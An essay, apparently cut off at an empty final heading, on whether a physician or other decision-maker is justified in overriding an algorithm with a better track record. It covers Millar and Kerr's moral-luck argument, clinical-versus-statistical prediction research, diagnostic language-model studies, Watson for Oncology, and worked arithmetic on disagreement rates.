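# When Overriding a More Accurate Algorithm Is Justified

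## What it means to override a more accurate machine

Overriding a machine means replacing its recommendation with a human decision, or stopping it from doing what it was about to do. The opposite is deference, which means acting on the machine's output despite disagreeing with it. Overriding needs little defence when the machine has broken down or its measured results over many past cases of the same kind are poor, but it is much harder to defend when those results are better than the person's.

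Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old who comes to hospital with symptoms that fit either a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach or bowel complaint. The attending physician suspects a stomach or bowel complaint and recommends outpatient follow-up. The hospital's diagnostic system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission with further heart tests. Pozzi and Jongsma don't assume that the system has the better record on patients like this one. If it did, the physician would be overriding a more accurate machine by sending the patient home. She would still have the authority to do so, but the question is what would make it right.

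### Substituting, blocking and adjusting

People use the word "override" for several acts, and these demand different things of the person who does them.

If the physician discharges the patient, she substitutes her own choice for the system's. She needs her own view of what is wrong, and she has to carry out the decision as well as make it. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* describes two early American space flights that show how taking over can go well or badly. When the automatic controls on John Glenn's capsule began to waste fuel, Glenn steered by hand. Before re-entry he tried the automatic system again, found that it worked, and corrected it only slightly. On the next orbital flight, Scott Carpenter left the manual and automatic systems running together for ten minutes, ran out of fuel during re-entry and came down 250 miles from his target. Glenn's decision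 was easy to justify because the equipment had visibly failed, whereas the physician has no such sign that the system is wrong.

Blocking a machine's action requires less knowledge than substituting another. A passenger who presses the stop button in a self-driving car needs to believe that the car should not do what it is doing, but she does not need to know what it should do instead. Whether blocking is wise depends on what happens when the machine doesn't act. Cancelling a drug order usually leaves time to think, whereas stopping suddenly in fast traffic is itself dangerous. Sometimes blocking has the same effect as substituting, as when a physician cancels an admission order that the hospital's software has already placed and the patient goes home.

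She might also keep the recommendation but change how much weight she gives it. She could hold the patient for a few hours and run one more blood test, which is more than she thought necessary but less than the system recommended. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested a simple version of this in an experiment described in Behavioral Scientist. Their subjects predicted students' class rank with help from an algorithm. Some could use either the algorithm's forecast unchanged or their own judgement, while others could adjust the forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentage points. People who could adjust the forecast, even slightly, were more willing to use it. Those who adjusted it did worse than the algorithm alone but better than those who relied entirely on their own judgement.

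An adjustment is an override in the full sense only if it changes what happens. Suppose a hospital admits everyone whose estimated risk of a cardiac event is above 20 percent. A physician who lowers a patient's estimate from 70 to 65 percent doesn't change the decision to admit, but lowering it from 22 to 18 percent sends the patient home.

### Formulas against judgement since 1954

Researchers were comparing people with mechanical rules long before anyone built a diagnostic system on a language model. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about two ways of turning information about a person into a forecast. In one, a clinician weighs the information in her head. In the other, a formula or table combines it by a fixed rule. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, that had set the two against each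 other on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a trainee would succeed. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. (Meehl did allow for an exception, a rare and decisive fact that the formula leaves out, which people now call a broken-leg case.)

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about health and human behaviour with mechanical predictions. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The clinicians' experience made no difference to the pattern. In about half of the studies, the two methods were about equally accurate. This matters for the ethics of overriding because,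 in such cases, someone who follows her own judgement instead of the formula gives up little accuracy on average.

Meehl's formulas used a few coded facts, while current systems read the patient's notes and choose which tests to order. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors, correctly diagnosed about 83 percent of 304 difficult published cases, compared with about 36 percent for physicians who could look things up, according to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An April 2026 paper in *Science*, as summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, tested an OpenAI model on 76 real emergency cases. At first triage, the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 50.0 to 55.3 percent for the physicians. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* compared five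 models with junior physicians on 154 emergency patients at a hospital in Zhejiang, China. The best model got the main diagnosis right for 86 to 90 percent of patients, and the junior physicians for 77.5 percent.

### What "more accurate" means

Most of this debate uses the standard that Millar and Kerr give in their chapter *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*. They call a machine an "expert robot" when strong evidence shows that it consistently performs a well-defined expert task better, on average, than the average human expert. To apply that standard, someone has to collect the cases, decide which outcome counts as success and choose the people to compare the machine with.

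An average over many cases leaves open who is right in this one. Behavioral Scientist gives the example of an algorithm that is right 75 percent of the time and a person who is right 65 percent of the time, with a single new case in front of them. A little arithmetic shows how far the average reaches. Take 100 yes-or-no cases. The algorithm errs in 25 and the person in 35. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the outcome of their disagreements depends on how many errors they share:

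| Cases in which both err | Disagreements | Person right | Person's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 25 | 42% |
| 8.75 (errors independent) | 42.5 | 16.25 | 38% |
| 25 (the person also makes every error the algorithm makes) | 10 | 0 | 0% |

If the machine is right 75 percent of the time and the person 65 percent, she is right in fewer than half of their disagreements, however the errors fall. This is the arithmetical core of the case for deference. But her share could be anywhere from zero to 42 percent, so someone who knows only the two averages can't tell whether her dissent is worthless or nearly as good as a coin toss. She also can't easily pick out the cases in which she is right. If people could do that systematically, as Behavioral Scientist points out, they could use the same signs to improve the algorithm.

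The choice of outcome matters just as much. The physician with the 68-year-old has to choose between a hospital bed and home, but most of the headline results measure whether the right disease appears on a list. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the *Science* paper, acknowledges that emergency decisions often depend more on triage, where the patient goes next and immediate management than on diagnostic accuracy. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, described the task as a blinded second opinion, "not real-time decision-making or patient management".

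The answers a study counts as correct can also determine its result. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, researchers in Thessaloniki ran seven language models on the records of 39,375 emergency patients and checked whether each model assigned the same level of urgency as the physicians had. The best models matched the physicians in 61.7 percent of cases. No model could have beaten the physicians on this test, because it counted the physicians' decisions as correct.

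Even when the correct diagnoses are reliably known, a single accuracy score can hide a difference in caution. A system that recommends admission for nearly everyone with chest pain will miss very few heart attacks, but it will also admit many people who have indigestion. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that the differences between rules and clinicians were largely explained by the two probably using different thresholds for calling a patient ill. Which is preferable for a given condition then depends on the benefit of a correct alarm and the harm of a false one.

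A machine's measured advantage also depends on which physicians it is compared with. In 2025 Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO solved 85.5 percent of its cases, while 21 experienced American and British physicians averaged 20 percent, figures that PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* repeats. The system's preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), put its accuracy at four times that of experienced physicians. By October 2026, when the comparison was with physicians who could look things up, Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) gave the advantage as "more than twice". The system's own score had hardly changed, so most of the difference came from the physicians' higher score.

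In the Boston emergency cases, the human baseline was two attending physicians in internal medicine, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the preprint, which covered 79 cases, the model's lead over the better of the two shrank as more information came in, from about 11 percentage points at triage to about 4 at admission. A physician who has examined the patient and seen the first test results is therefore overriding a model with a smaller advantage than the triage figure suggests. She may also be better than the average expert, and Millar and Kerr's definition requires the machine to beat only the average. But few physicians have measured their own record, and feeling above average is poor evidence of being above average.

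### Evidence and expertise

Evidence-based practice is the professional norm of choosing the action that the best available evidence favours. Its classic statement in medicine, the *BMJ* editorial *Evidence based medicine* (Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1996), defines it as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about individual patients. The editorial describes this as combining evidence from systematic research with clinical expertise, meaning the proficiency and judgement that come with experience, including skill in diagnosis and attention to what the patient wants. "Neither alone is enough", because clinicians need current evidence to stay up to date and expertise to recognise when even excellent evidence does not fit a patient.

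Sackett and colleagues offer support to both sides of a dispute about overriding. They hold that a physician's expertise decides whether external evidence applies to the individual patient at all, which favors the physician. But they also calculate that a general physician who wanted to keep up with the journals would have to read 19 articles every day of the year, at a time when British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week. This favors the machine, because software has no such limit on how much it can read.

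The definition also dates from a time when evidence came as general findings. A trial showed that a drug worked in a certain kind of patient, and the clinician judged whether the person in front of her was that kind of patient. A diagnostic system gives an answer about the particular patient, so it makes a judgment that Sackett and colleagues reserved for the clinician's expertise. If the system has the better record at that step too, appealing to expertise no longer settles whose judgment to follow, because the quality of that expertise is in dispute.

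Sackett and colleagues say in the editorial that researchers should measure a diagnostic test's accuracy in patients whom clinicians actually suspect of having the disorder. The same standard applies to the evidence about the machine. The 304 cases behind the MAI-DxO figures come from a journal's series of difficult diagnostic conferences, so they are very different from the cases an emergency department sees on an ordinary evening. The Boston patients, selected at random from one hospital's emergency room, are much more typical.

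Giving physicians the machine's answer does not by itself combine the two kinds of knowledge. Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier results on six diagnostic vignettes, where the median score was 92 percent for the language model GPT-4 alone, 76 percent for physicians who could consult it, and 74 percent for physicians with conventional resources. Most of the model's advantage did not carry over to the physicians who could use it. The medians don't show how often those physicians rejected a correct answer from the model and how often they never got one from it.

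### Moral luck

Two neighbours neglect to salt their icy front steps. Nobody visits the first, but a postman slips on the second neighbour's steps and breaks his hip. The whole street blames the second neighbour, although he did exactly what the first one did. Philosophers call this moral luck, where praise or blame depends on something the person did not control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel brought the term into philosophy in the 1970s, and philosophers still disagree about whether the second neighbour deserves more blame.

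Luck can also make a person's decision look better than it was. If the physician sends the 68-year-old home and the trouble turns out to be indigestion, her colleagues may admire her instinct, but they may call the same decision reckless if the patient has a heart attack that night. She knew the same things in both cases when she signed the discharge. Millar and Kerr hold that when there is no time to compare reasons, every successful override of a better machine is luck of this kind.

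Any justification for the physician's override therefore has to be available before the outcome is known. When she decides, she knows that the system does better than physicians on average, but she believes that it is wrong about this patient. She has to either admit the patient or send them home, and she cannot avoid the choice by waiting, because an untreated heart condition may get worse.

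## The argument that overriding a better machine succeeds only by luck

Millar and Kerr think the physician should admit the patient. In their view, she should follow the hospital's system if it has the better record and there is no time to find out why she and the system disagree. They wrote the first version of this argument for the We Robot conference in Miami in 2012. Their main example is Watson, the IBM question-answering computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and their second is Google's driverless car.

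### Why a machine can count as an expert

Millar and Kerr explain why they call a machine that outperforms the average expert an expert robot rather than a very good tool. A factory welding robot does exactly what its programmers planned, and a surprise means that something has gone wrong. Watson's programmers, by contrast, could not predict its answers even though they could read every line of its code.

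Millar and Kerr compare this to human expertise. The sociologist Harry Collins found that scientists often could not repeat an experiment from its written method, and had to work beside someone who had already done it. Part of the original scientist's expertise was something she could not write down. Watson's code likewise doesn't fully explain its success, so Millar and Kerr call Watson an expert "in a weak sense", without supposing that it understands anything.

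On this view, an expert doesn't have to be able to explain its decisions. Millar and Kerr treat explaining as one of the things experts such as doctors do, but they treat the success rate as what makes a machine an expert. On the quiz show, Watson displayed its three best answers with its confidence in each, which they count as a rudimentary explanation. The hospital's system could therefore qualify as an expert even if nobody could say why it recommended admitting this patient.

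### The pull of evidence

Under evidence-based practice, a pharmacist should recommend acetaminophen for a high fever if the evidence shows that it works better than the alternatives. Millar and Kerr call the force of such evidence its "normative pull". They argue that it also applies to the choice of who decides, because studies showing that a machine gets better results than experts are evidence for letting the machine decide. On this view, a hospital that keeps its physicians in charge of a task the machine does better is like a pharmacist who recommends the less effective medicine. The machine's output would have authority over the decision, rather than being one more piece of information for the physician to weigh.

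Going from evidence about treatments to evidence about decision-makers is a large step. Millar and Kerr take their definition of evidence-based medicine from Sackett and colleagues, who also wrote in *Evidence based medicine* that outside evidence "can never replace" clinical expertise. Millar and Kerr need outside evidence to replace that expertise for tasks at which the machine is better. They admit in a footnote that once nobody can follow how a machine reaches its decisions, its success is the only evidence left, and it becomes harder to describe what it does as evidence-based.

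A comparison with specialists may support the move better than a comparison with drugs. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read a brain scan should adopt the opinion of someone who reads scans for a living. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that the specialist should, for the same reason, adopt the opinion of a machine that surpasses the specialist in the same ways that the specialist surpasses the general practitioner. They say this obligation holds "everything being equal", and they do not discuss luck.

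### Four combinations of right and wrong

The robot and the human expert can each be right or wrong, which gives four situations. If both give advice that turns out well, nobody asks who should have decided. If both give advice that turns out badly, putting the other one in charge would have changed nothing, and Millar and Kerr think the human would be at least as much to blame as the robot. Who has authority matters only when the robot and the human disagree, so Millar and Kerr set aside the two situations in which they agree.

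Suppose the system is right that the patient has a serious heart condition. If the physician defers to it, the patient gets treatment, and the physician can justify trusting a machine by pointing to its results. If she overrides it and the patient dies, the family will ask why she went against a system with a better record than hers. Millar and Kerr think she would find this hard to answer, as would whoever gave her the authority to override the system.

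She might reply that the signs of a stomach complaint were clear. But experts who disagree usually each think their own reasons are clearly better, so appealing to clarity can't settle the disagreement. If two equally confident physicians disagree, a hospital might reasonably follow the senior one, because she has probably been right more often. If track records should settle such disagreements, the hospital should follow the robot. Millar and Kerr therefore reject even a rule that lets humans override the machine only when they have "clear" evidence against it.

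If the system is wrong and the patient has indigestion, an override spares the patient a night in hospital and a series of heart tests. Millar and Kerr cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's suggestion that people may hold robots to a higher standard than human experts, perhaps because they fear that a mistaken machine could overrule a person. Millar and Kerr accept that people who suffer from a machine's mistake will be angry, but they deny that this justifies giving humans the last word. A rule adopted because the robot is sometimes wrong would also apply when it is right.

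The physician can't tell which of these situations she is in until she sees what happens to the patient. In both, the system recommends admission, she favours discharge, and the system has the better record. Millar and Kerr conclude that, for anyone who accepts the normative pull of evidence, successful overrides "are always cases of moral luck". They allow that a successful override can be a real instance of human expertise outdoing the robot's. The physician may have read the patient correctly and with skill, but she had no good reason to trust her reading over the system's better record, so she was lucky that acting on it turned out well.

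They compare her to someone who has to treat a patient quickly and gives one drug although the evidence favours another. The patient may recover, but "that is no justification for the decision". The comparison shows persuasively that a recovery can't supply a reason that was missing when the drug was given. It is less persuasive about overrides in general, because the person in the example has no reason to choose the less supported drug. If that person had read in the notes that the patient was allergic to the other drug, we wouldn't attribute the recovery to luck.

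### What Millar and Kerr concede

Millar and Kerr exclude plain malfunctions from their argument. During its televised match, Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about American airports, and a person who saw a medical system make a mistake of that kind would be right to overrule it. They even think that hospitals may at first need people as a safeguard against such errors. But they warn that errors are hard to recognise at the time, and that the robot's record will count against anyone who believes she has found one. A robot may also make a mistake in an unfamiliar situation through what they call "inexperience" rather than a fault in its code, and its programmers may then have to retrain it, much as a hospital would retrain a person.

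Millar and Kerr also exclude cases in which people have time to compare the reasons on both sides. An oncologist who doubts a machine's choice of cancer treatment can usually look into it before the treatment starts, whereas a driver in fast traffic can't. They call the unhurried cases "relatively unproblematic", but they don't say whose judgment should prevail if comparing reasons doesn't settle the disagreement. They expect that a panel of human experts may one day study a robot's reasons closely and still disagree with it, which they think would make the question of authority more pressing. The emergencies they discuss partly stand in for such disputes.

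Their last concession is to call overriding an expert robot ethically problematic only "ceteris paribus", or other things being equal. They don't list what would make other things unequal, but Bjerring and Busch give two possible examples: practical know-how that no one can encode in a machine, and a patient's right to refuse care that relies on AI. The second could matter a good deal in an emergency department. If the patient refuses to have a computer involved in the decision, the physician may have to set its recommendation aside even if she thinks it is probably correct.

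Kerr noted on his website that he and Millar had not assessed "the trust and reliability factors" on which a decision to delegate depends. This is a substantial omission, because a physician deciding whether to defer needs to know how reliable the system is for patients like hers.

### The paradox of unexplained decisions

Millar and Kerr find a paradox in their own position. Evidence-based reasoning leads the hospital to put the robot in charge, but when one of the robot's decisions goes badly, the hospital may have no evidence to justify that decision. Suppose a physician wanted to admit a patient, but the hospital followed the robot's recommendation to send the patient home, and the patient died. The hospital could show that the robot does better than physicians overall, but it might be unable to explain the robot's recommendation for this patient, and the physician's correct advice would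 be in the file.

They admit that cases like this make it easy to side with fictional doctors such as Gregory House, who trust their intuition over any machine, and one of the two authors is "deeply sympathetic". But they don't think this sympathy helps much if the robot is right nine times out of ten and the human seven. If those are overall scores on yes-or-no questions, the human is right in at most a quarter of the disagreements, so House would need some way to tell which ones he was right about.

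The paradox is weaker than it looks, because the hospital can have good evidence that the machine is reliable without knowing why it recommended discharge. Physicians already prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although nobody can fully explain why it works. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, considers that example and still objects to unexplained machine decisions, arguing that physicians who can't explain a decision to their patients give them less effective and less respectful care, even if the machine is reliable. He would allow such machines only for patients in dire straits, or where the physician can confirm the result herself. His objection is a reason to be wary of using the hospital's system, but it gives the physician no reason to think the system is wrong about her patient.

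The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports a better objection to the comparison with drugs. People often assume that the effects measured in a drug trial will carry over to ordinary practice. But a machine-learning model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city, because the patients or the data differ from those its developers tested it on. Lithium's record therefore supports the next prescription better than a diagnostic system's record supports its next diagnosis. If nobody can see how the system works, it is also harder to notice that the move has made it less accurate.

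### The argument in five premises

Millar and Kerr present their argument through scenarios. Written out, it has five premises about the situation in which the person has to decide:

1. The machine has a better record at this task than human experts have.
2. That record covers the case at hand.
3. The person has no further reliable evidence that the machine is wrong this time.
4. The person and the machine are pursuing the same aim.
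5. There is no time to settle the dispute by examining the reasons on each side.

If the machine's better record applies to this patient and the physician has no other evidence, the machine is more likely than she is to be right. Because both want the same thing, the answer more likely to be right is also the better one to act on, and because time is short, she can't improve her evidence before acting. Under the norm of evidence-based practice, she therefore ought to defer. If she overrides the machine and the patient does well, nothing she knew at the time explains her success.

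Dropping any one of the five assumptions restores a reason to override the machine, and Millar and Kerr argue for only one of them at any length.

An expert robot has, by definition, a better record than physicians. This is fair in a philosophical argument, but anyone who wants to apply the conclusion to an actual machine has to show that the machine has such a record. If it only matches physicians, its record gives a physician no reason to prefer its answer to her own.

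They assume that the machine's record covers the case at hand. Their definition requires a "well-defined" set of tasks, and their remark about inexperience shows they know a robot can meet something new. But they don't ask how a person would recognise that this has happened. If the hospital had tested its system only on people under 60, the results would give the physician little reason to defer to it about a 68-year-old.

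Millar and Kerr defend the premise that the physician has no further evidence by arguing that both sides in a dispute between experts find their own reasons clear. That argument works against a physician who can only say that she is sure, but not against one who has noticed that the blood sample the system relied on carries another patient's name, because anyone can read the label. When Millar and Kerr write that the two choices "look identical" before the outcome, they assume that she has noticed no such error. Much of their case is also against giving humans "blanket" authority, which would let the physician prevail whether or not she had a reason that others could check. A rule that required such a reason would be harder to dismiss.

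Bjerring and Busch explicitly make the corresponding assumption that future systems will have more information than even expert humans do. They also report a study of retinal scans that shows how much this assumption matters. A deep-learning system made errors in 5.5 percent of its referral recommendations, compared with 6.7 and 6.8 percent for the two best specialists. The gap between the system and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also see the patients' histories and notes, as they normally would.

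The argument also assumes a shared aim. Millar and Kerr write of "desirable" outcomes without saying who decides what is desirable. This hardly matters with a fever, because everyone wants it to come down. But suppose the system's designers set it to recommend admission whenever there is even a small chance of a cardiac event. Suppose also that the patient is his disabled wife's only carer and badly wants to go home. The physician could accept the system's record and its estimate of the risk, and still override its recommendation and discharge him.

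Time is short because of the cases they chose. They don't claim that experts are usually in such a hurry, and the 68-year-old's case may not be so urgent. If the patient is stable and a blood test would settle the matter within an hour, the physician can order it, and she need not defer to the algorithm or send the patient home before the result arrives.

### Kerr's later case for keeping physicians involved

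Kerr returned to the subject in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), written with the law professor Michael Froomkin and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau. They accept that machines will become better than physicians at some kinds of diagnosis, but they still want physicians to take a meaningful part in it. They worry about where new knowledge would come from if hospitals always did what the machine recommended. The records from which its successors learn would contain only the results of its own decisions. If the machine kept making the same mistake with a certain set of symptoms, no case in the records would show that a different diagnosis leads to better treatment. Physicians who sometimes decide differently add such cases to the records.

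Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that this has drawbacks. A patient whose physician overrules a correct diagnosis is worse off than if the machine had decided alone, and a mistaken override gives the machine nothing useful to learn from. Only overrides that improve on the machine's decision help, and these will become rarer as the machine becomes more accurate. Froomkin and colleagues say that nobody can yet know whether there would be enough of them.

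Even an override that succeeded by luck could help future patients by showing where the machine goes wrong. This doesn't refute the earlier argument about luck, but it changes the assumption about aims, because the interests of future patients now count alongside those of the person in the emergency department. A physician could hardly tell the 68-year-old that she was rejecting the better diagnosis for the sake of the hospital's data. The argument is much stronger as a reason for a health system to keep physicians involved and able to disagree.

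### Watson's later history in medicine

Millar and Kerr expected Watson's descendants to become the leading medical experts in their fields if they did as well in medicine as Watson had on television. Watson did not come close to this in cancer care. The fullest account is Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT. Three years after IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, only a few dozen hospitals had adopted it, and no independent study had examined whether it worked. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent more than three years and $60 million on a separate Watson project before shelving it.

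The reporters also found that Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from a couple of dozen physicians at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, not from the system's own analysis of the medical literature. At one training session, three of them had to decide what it should advise for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. They had little evidence, but gave an answer because the system required one. Later training on real cases taught it which treatments Sloan Kettering's physicians preferred, without taking into account how long the patients lived.

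Fortune (2018) reported on internal documents, seen by STAT, that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from IBM's Watson. The report attributed these to training on hypothetical patients. No patient had come to harm, and IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date. By 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M.

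Most published research on the system measured how often it agreed with doctors. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies covering 2,463 patients, none of them randomised trials. In about 82 percent of the cases they could compare, Watson either recommended or listed for consideration the treatment that a hospital's team of specialists had chosen. When they counted only the treatments Watson recommended, agreement fell to about 53 percent. As with the Thessaloniki triage test, neither figure could show that the machine was better than the specialists.

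Watson for Oncology therefore never met Millar and Kerr's definition of an expert robot. The argument about luck didn't apply to an oncologist who overrode it in 2017, because it didn't have a better record than she did. In effect, she was disagreeing with a group of colleagues in New York. The argument isn't invalid just because this example was badly chosen, and several newer diagnostic systems have at least beaten physicians in direct comparisons, which Watson for Oncology never did.

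Watson's history shows how easily people can credit a machine with a record it doesn't have. Scientific American reported that a senior physician at a Florida hospital that used the system described it to patients as "a worldwide consultation". Someone who believes that will feel as obliged to defer as if the evidence existed. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR, a system that screens photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Froomkin and colleagues note that it was the first such device allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its task is far narrower than Watson's task of choosing cancer treatments, so it is much easier to measure how well it works and on which patients.

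## First check: whether the machine's record covers the case at hand

In Millar and Kerr's example, a machine is right nine times out of ten and a physician seven, so the physician should expect to be wrong when they disagree. But she can't easily tell whether those figures hold for the patient in front of her. The machine's record can be accurate and still be based on other patients, another hospital or a slightly different question.

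### Nine out of ten against seven out of ten

Suppose that each decision has two options, admit or discharge, and that exactly one of them is right. The physician and the machine each judge the same 100 patients without seeing the other's answer. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is no more likely to err on a case the machine gets wrong than on any other. The cases then divide as follows:

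| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Physician wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The physician and the machine disagree about 34 patients. The machine is right in 27 of these cases and the physician in 7, so she is right roughly one time in five when they disagree.

Her errors may not be independent of the machine's, but this can't help her much. The patients they both get right count equally towards her 70 and the machine's 90, so the 20-point gap must come from the disagreements. The machine is right in 20 more of those than she is. She can be right in at most ten, because the machine makes only ten mistakes. The machine is then right in 30, so at best she is right in a quarter of the 40 disagreements.

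A physician who overrode the machine at every disagreement would get 70 patients right instead of 90. Overriding in a random half of the disagreements would give her 80. If she could somehow override only in the seven disagreements where she is right, she would get 97, more than either gets alone.

Between those extremes, the result depends on how well she chooses which disagreements to override. Each mistaken override cancels out a correct one, so more than half must be correct for her to improve on the machine's results. The machine is right in 27 of the disagreements and she is right in 7. Any sign she relies on, such as a strong feeling of certainty, must therefore be nearly four times as common in the cases where she is right as in those where she is wrong. Whether she has such a sign depends on what information she has that the machine lacks.

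### When both fail on the same cases

Some patients are hard for everyone, so the physician and the machine may err on the same ones. If she also errs on 6 of the 10 patients the machine gets wrong, she is right in only 4 of their 28 disagreements. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. With independent errors, both are wrong in 3 of the 66 cases in which they agree, but if she makes every mistake the machine makes, both are wrong in 10 of 80 such cases.

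Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that before hospitals adopt a language model for diagnosis, they measure how often it fails on the same cases as their clinicians. Clinicians would first write down their diagnosis and plan. The hospital would then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both against an agreed reference answer. They point out that two models can each be 90 percent accurate, while one fails on the same cases as the clinicians and the other catches what the clinicians miss.

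The audit's example uses 1,000 invented cases. Only the clinician errs in 8 percent of them, only the model in 6 percent, and both in 1.5 percent. Independent errors would coincide in only 0.71 percent, so the two err together about twice as often as chance would predict. Even so, when only one of them errs, the clinician is right in 60 of 140 cases, or 43 percent. She does far better than the physician in the table because the model's overall lead is only two percentage points. A small lead is only a weak reason to defer in any one disagreement, so someone told that a machine is "more accurate" should ask by how much.

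The evidence on how much human and machine errors overlap is mixed. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They also cite a finding that breast lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. But a 2025 comparison on 2,133 written cases found that the errors of language models were more similar to one another than to those of physicians.

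No hospital appears to have published the four-cell table of right and wrong answers for its own unaided clinicians and a fixed model. A reliable table would need a great many cases. One suggested rule is to reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were independent. Even if the clinician's and model's errors were independent, they would pass that test in only 3 percent of audits of 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits of 20,000.

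It also matters whether the clinician or the model answers first. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers looked back at a sample of 58 cases. The model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 percent of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. A physician who types "probably indigestion" into the system before asking for its opinion may learn very little if it agrees.

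### Which past cases count

A reference class is the group of past cases whose results someone uses to predict the present one, and a case usually fits more than one class. The 68-year-old is an emergency patient, a patient with chest or stomach symptoms, and a person over 65 at this hospital. The machine may predict well for one of these groups and badly for another.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients in the table are elderly and have several illnesses. The machine could be right about 76 of the other 80 and only 14 of these 20, which still makes 90. The physician could be right about 55 of the 80 and 15 of the 20, which still makes 70. For such a patient, her record would be slightly better than the machine's, although she is 20 points behind overall.

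Narrowing the class to match the patient more closely soon leaves too few cases to compare the physician with the machine. A machine that was right about 14 patients out of 20 could have a true success rate from about 48 to 85 percent, so if the physician was right about 15 of them, that is no evidence that she is better. She would need a larger sample, or some reason to expect the machine to be less accurate for such patients.

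Large averages can mislead in the same way. In Grove's meta-analysis, mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate than human judgment on average. But *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) points out that people and formulas did about equally well in all three of the meta-analysis's reoffending studies that measured accuracy. A parole officer who deferred to a formula because of the 10 percent average would be relying on an advantage it had not shown in her field.

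In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the tools courts use to predict whether someone will miss a hearing or reoffend. Researchers often measure the accuracy of such tools by the chance that a person who reoffends gets a higher risk score than a person who doesn't. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Published results for nine sentencing tools ranged from 0.42 to 0.82, and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. The reviewers conclude that the evidence is too weak to establish which tools are most reliable or how they would perform outside the settings in which they were studied.

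None of this shows that the person is right. The physician may herself have treated few patients like the 68-year-old. Her record is also based on a particular group of patients, usually a smaller one than the machine's.

### Records that no longer fit, or never did

A record can also go out of date. Suppose a hospital switches to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. Slightly raised results become common among patients who are not having a heart attack, and a system trained on the old test's results may recommend too many admissions. The machine also changes whenever its vendor updates it. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit after every material change of version, and they admit this will be hardest where vendors update often. A new version can be more accurate on average and still catch fewer of the clinicians' mistakes, if its remaining errors fall on the cases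 that clinicians also get wrong.

Test conditions may differ from working conditions for people as well as for the machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss laboratory experiments in which members of the public read a short description of a defendant and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend. In one well-known experiment they did relatively well, probably because they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Participants who got no feedback in other experiments were considerably less accurate. A judge gets no such feedback either, and has to find the relevant facts among police reports, victims' statements and what happens in the courtroom. These experiments therefore give her little idea of how she would compare with a risk tool at work.

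A study may measure only a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but researchers usually count new arrests or convictions. Arrests depend partly on how many police officers an area has, and some of the people arrested did nothing wrong. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes a model trained on convictions for this reason. Using convictions made it nearly certain that the people counted as reoffenders had reoffended, but it left out every crime that went undetected or did not end in a conviction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more trust in studies of missed court dates, because a court can record those accurately regardless of the number of police officers.

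Even when outcomes are measured perfectly, a useless tool can have a high percentage of correct predictions. If fewer than 5 percent of arrestees reoffend, a program that always predicts "will not reoffend" is right more than 95 percent of the time. It would be more accurate than nearly any judge but would never identify a dangerous defendant.

### The outcomes that nobody sees

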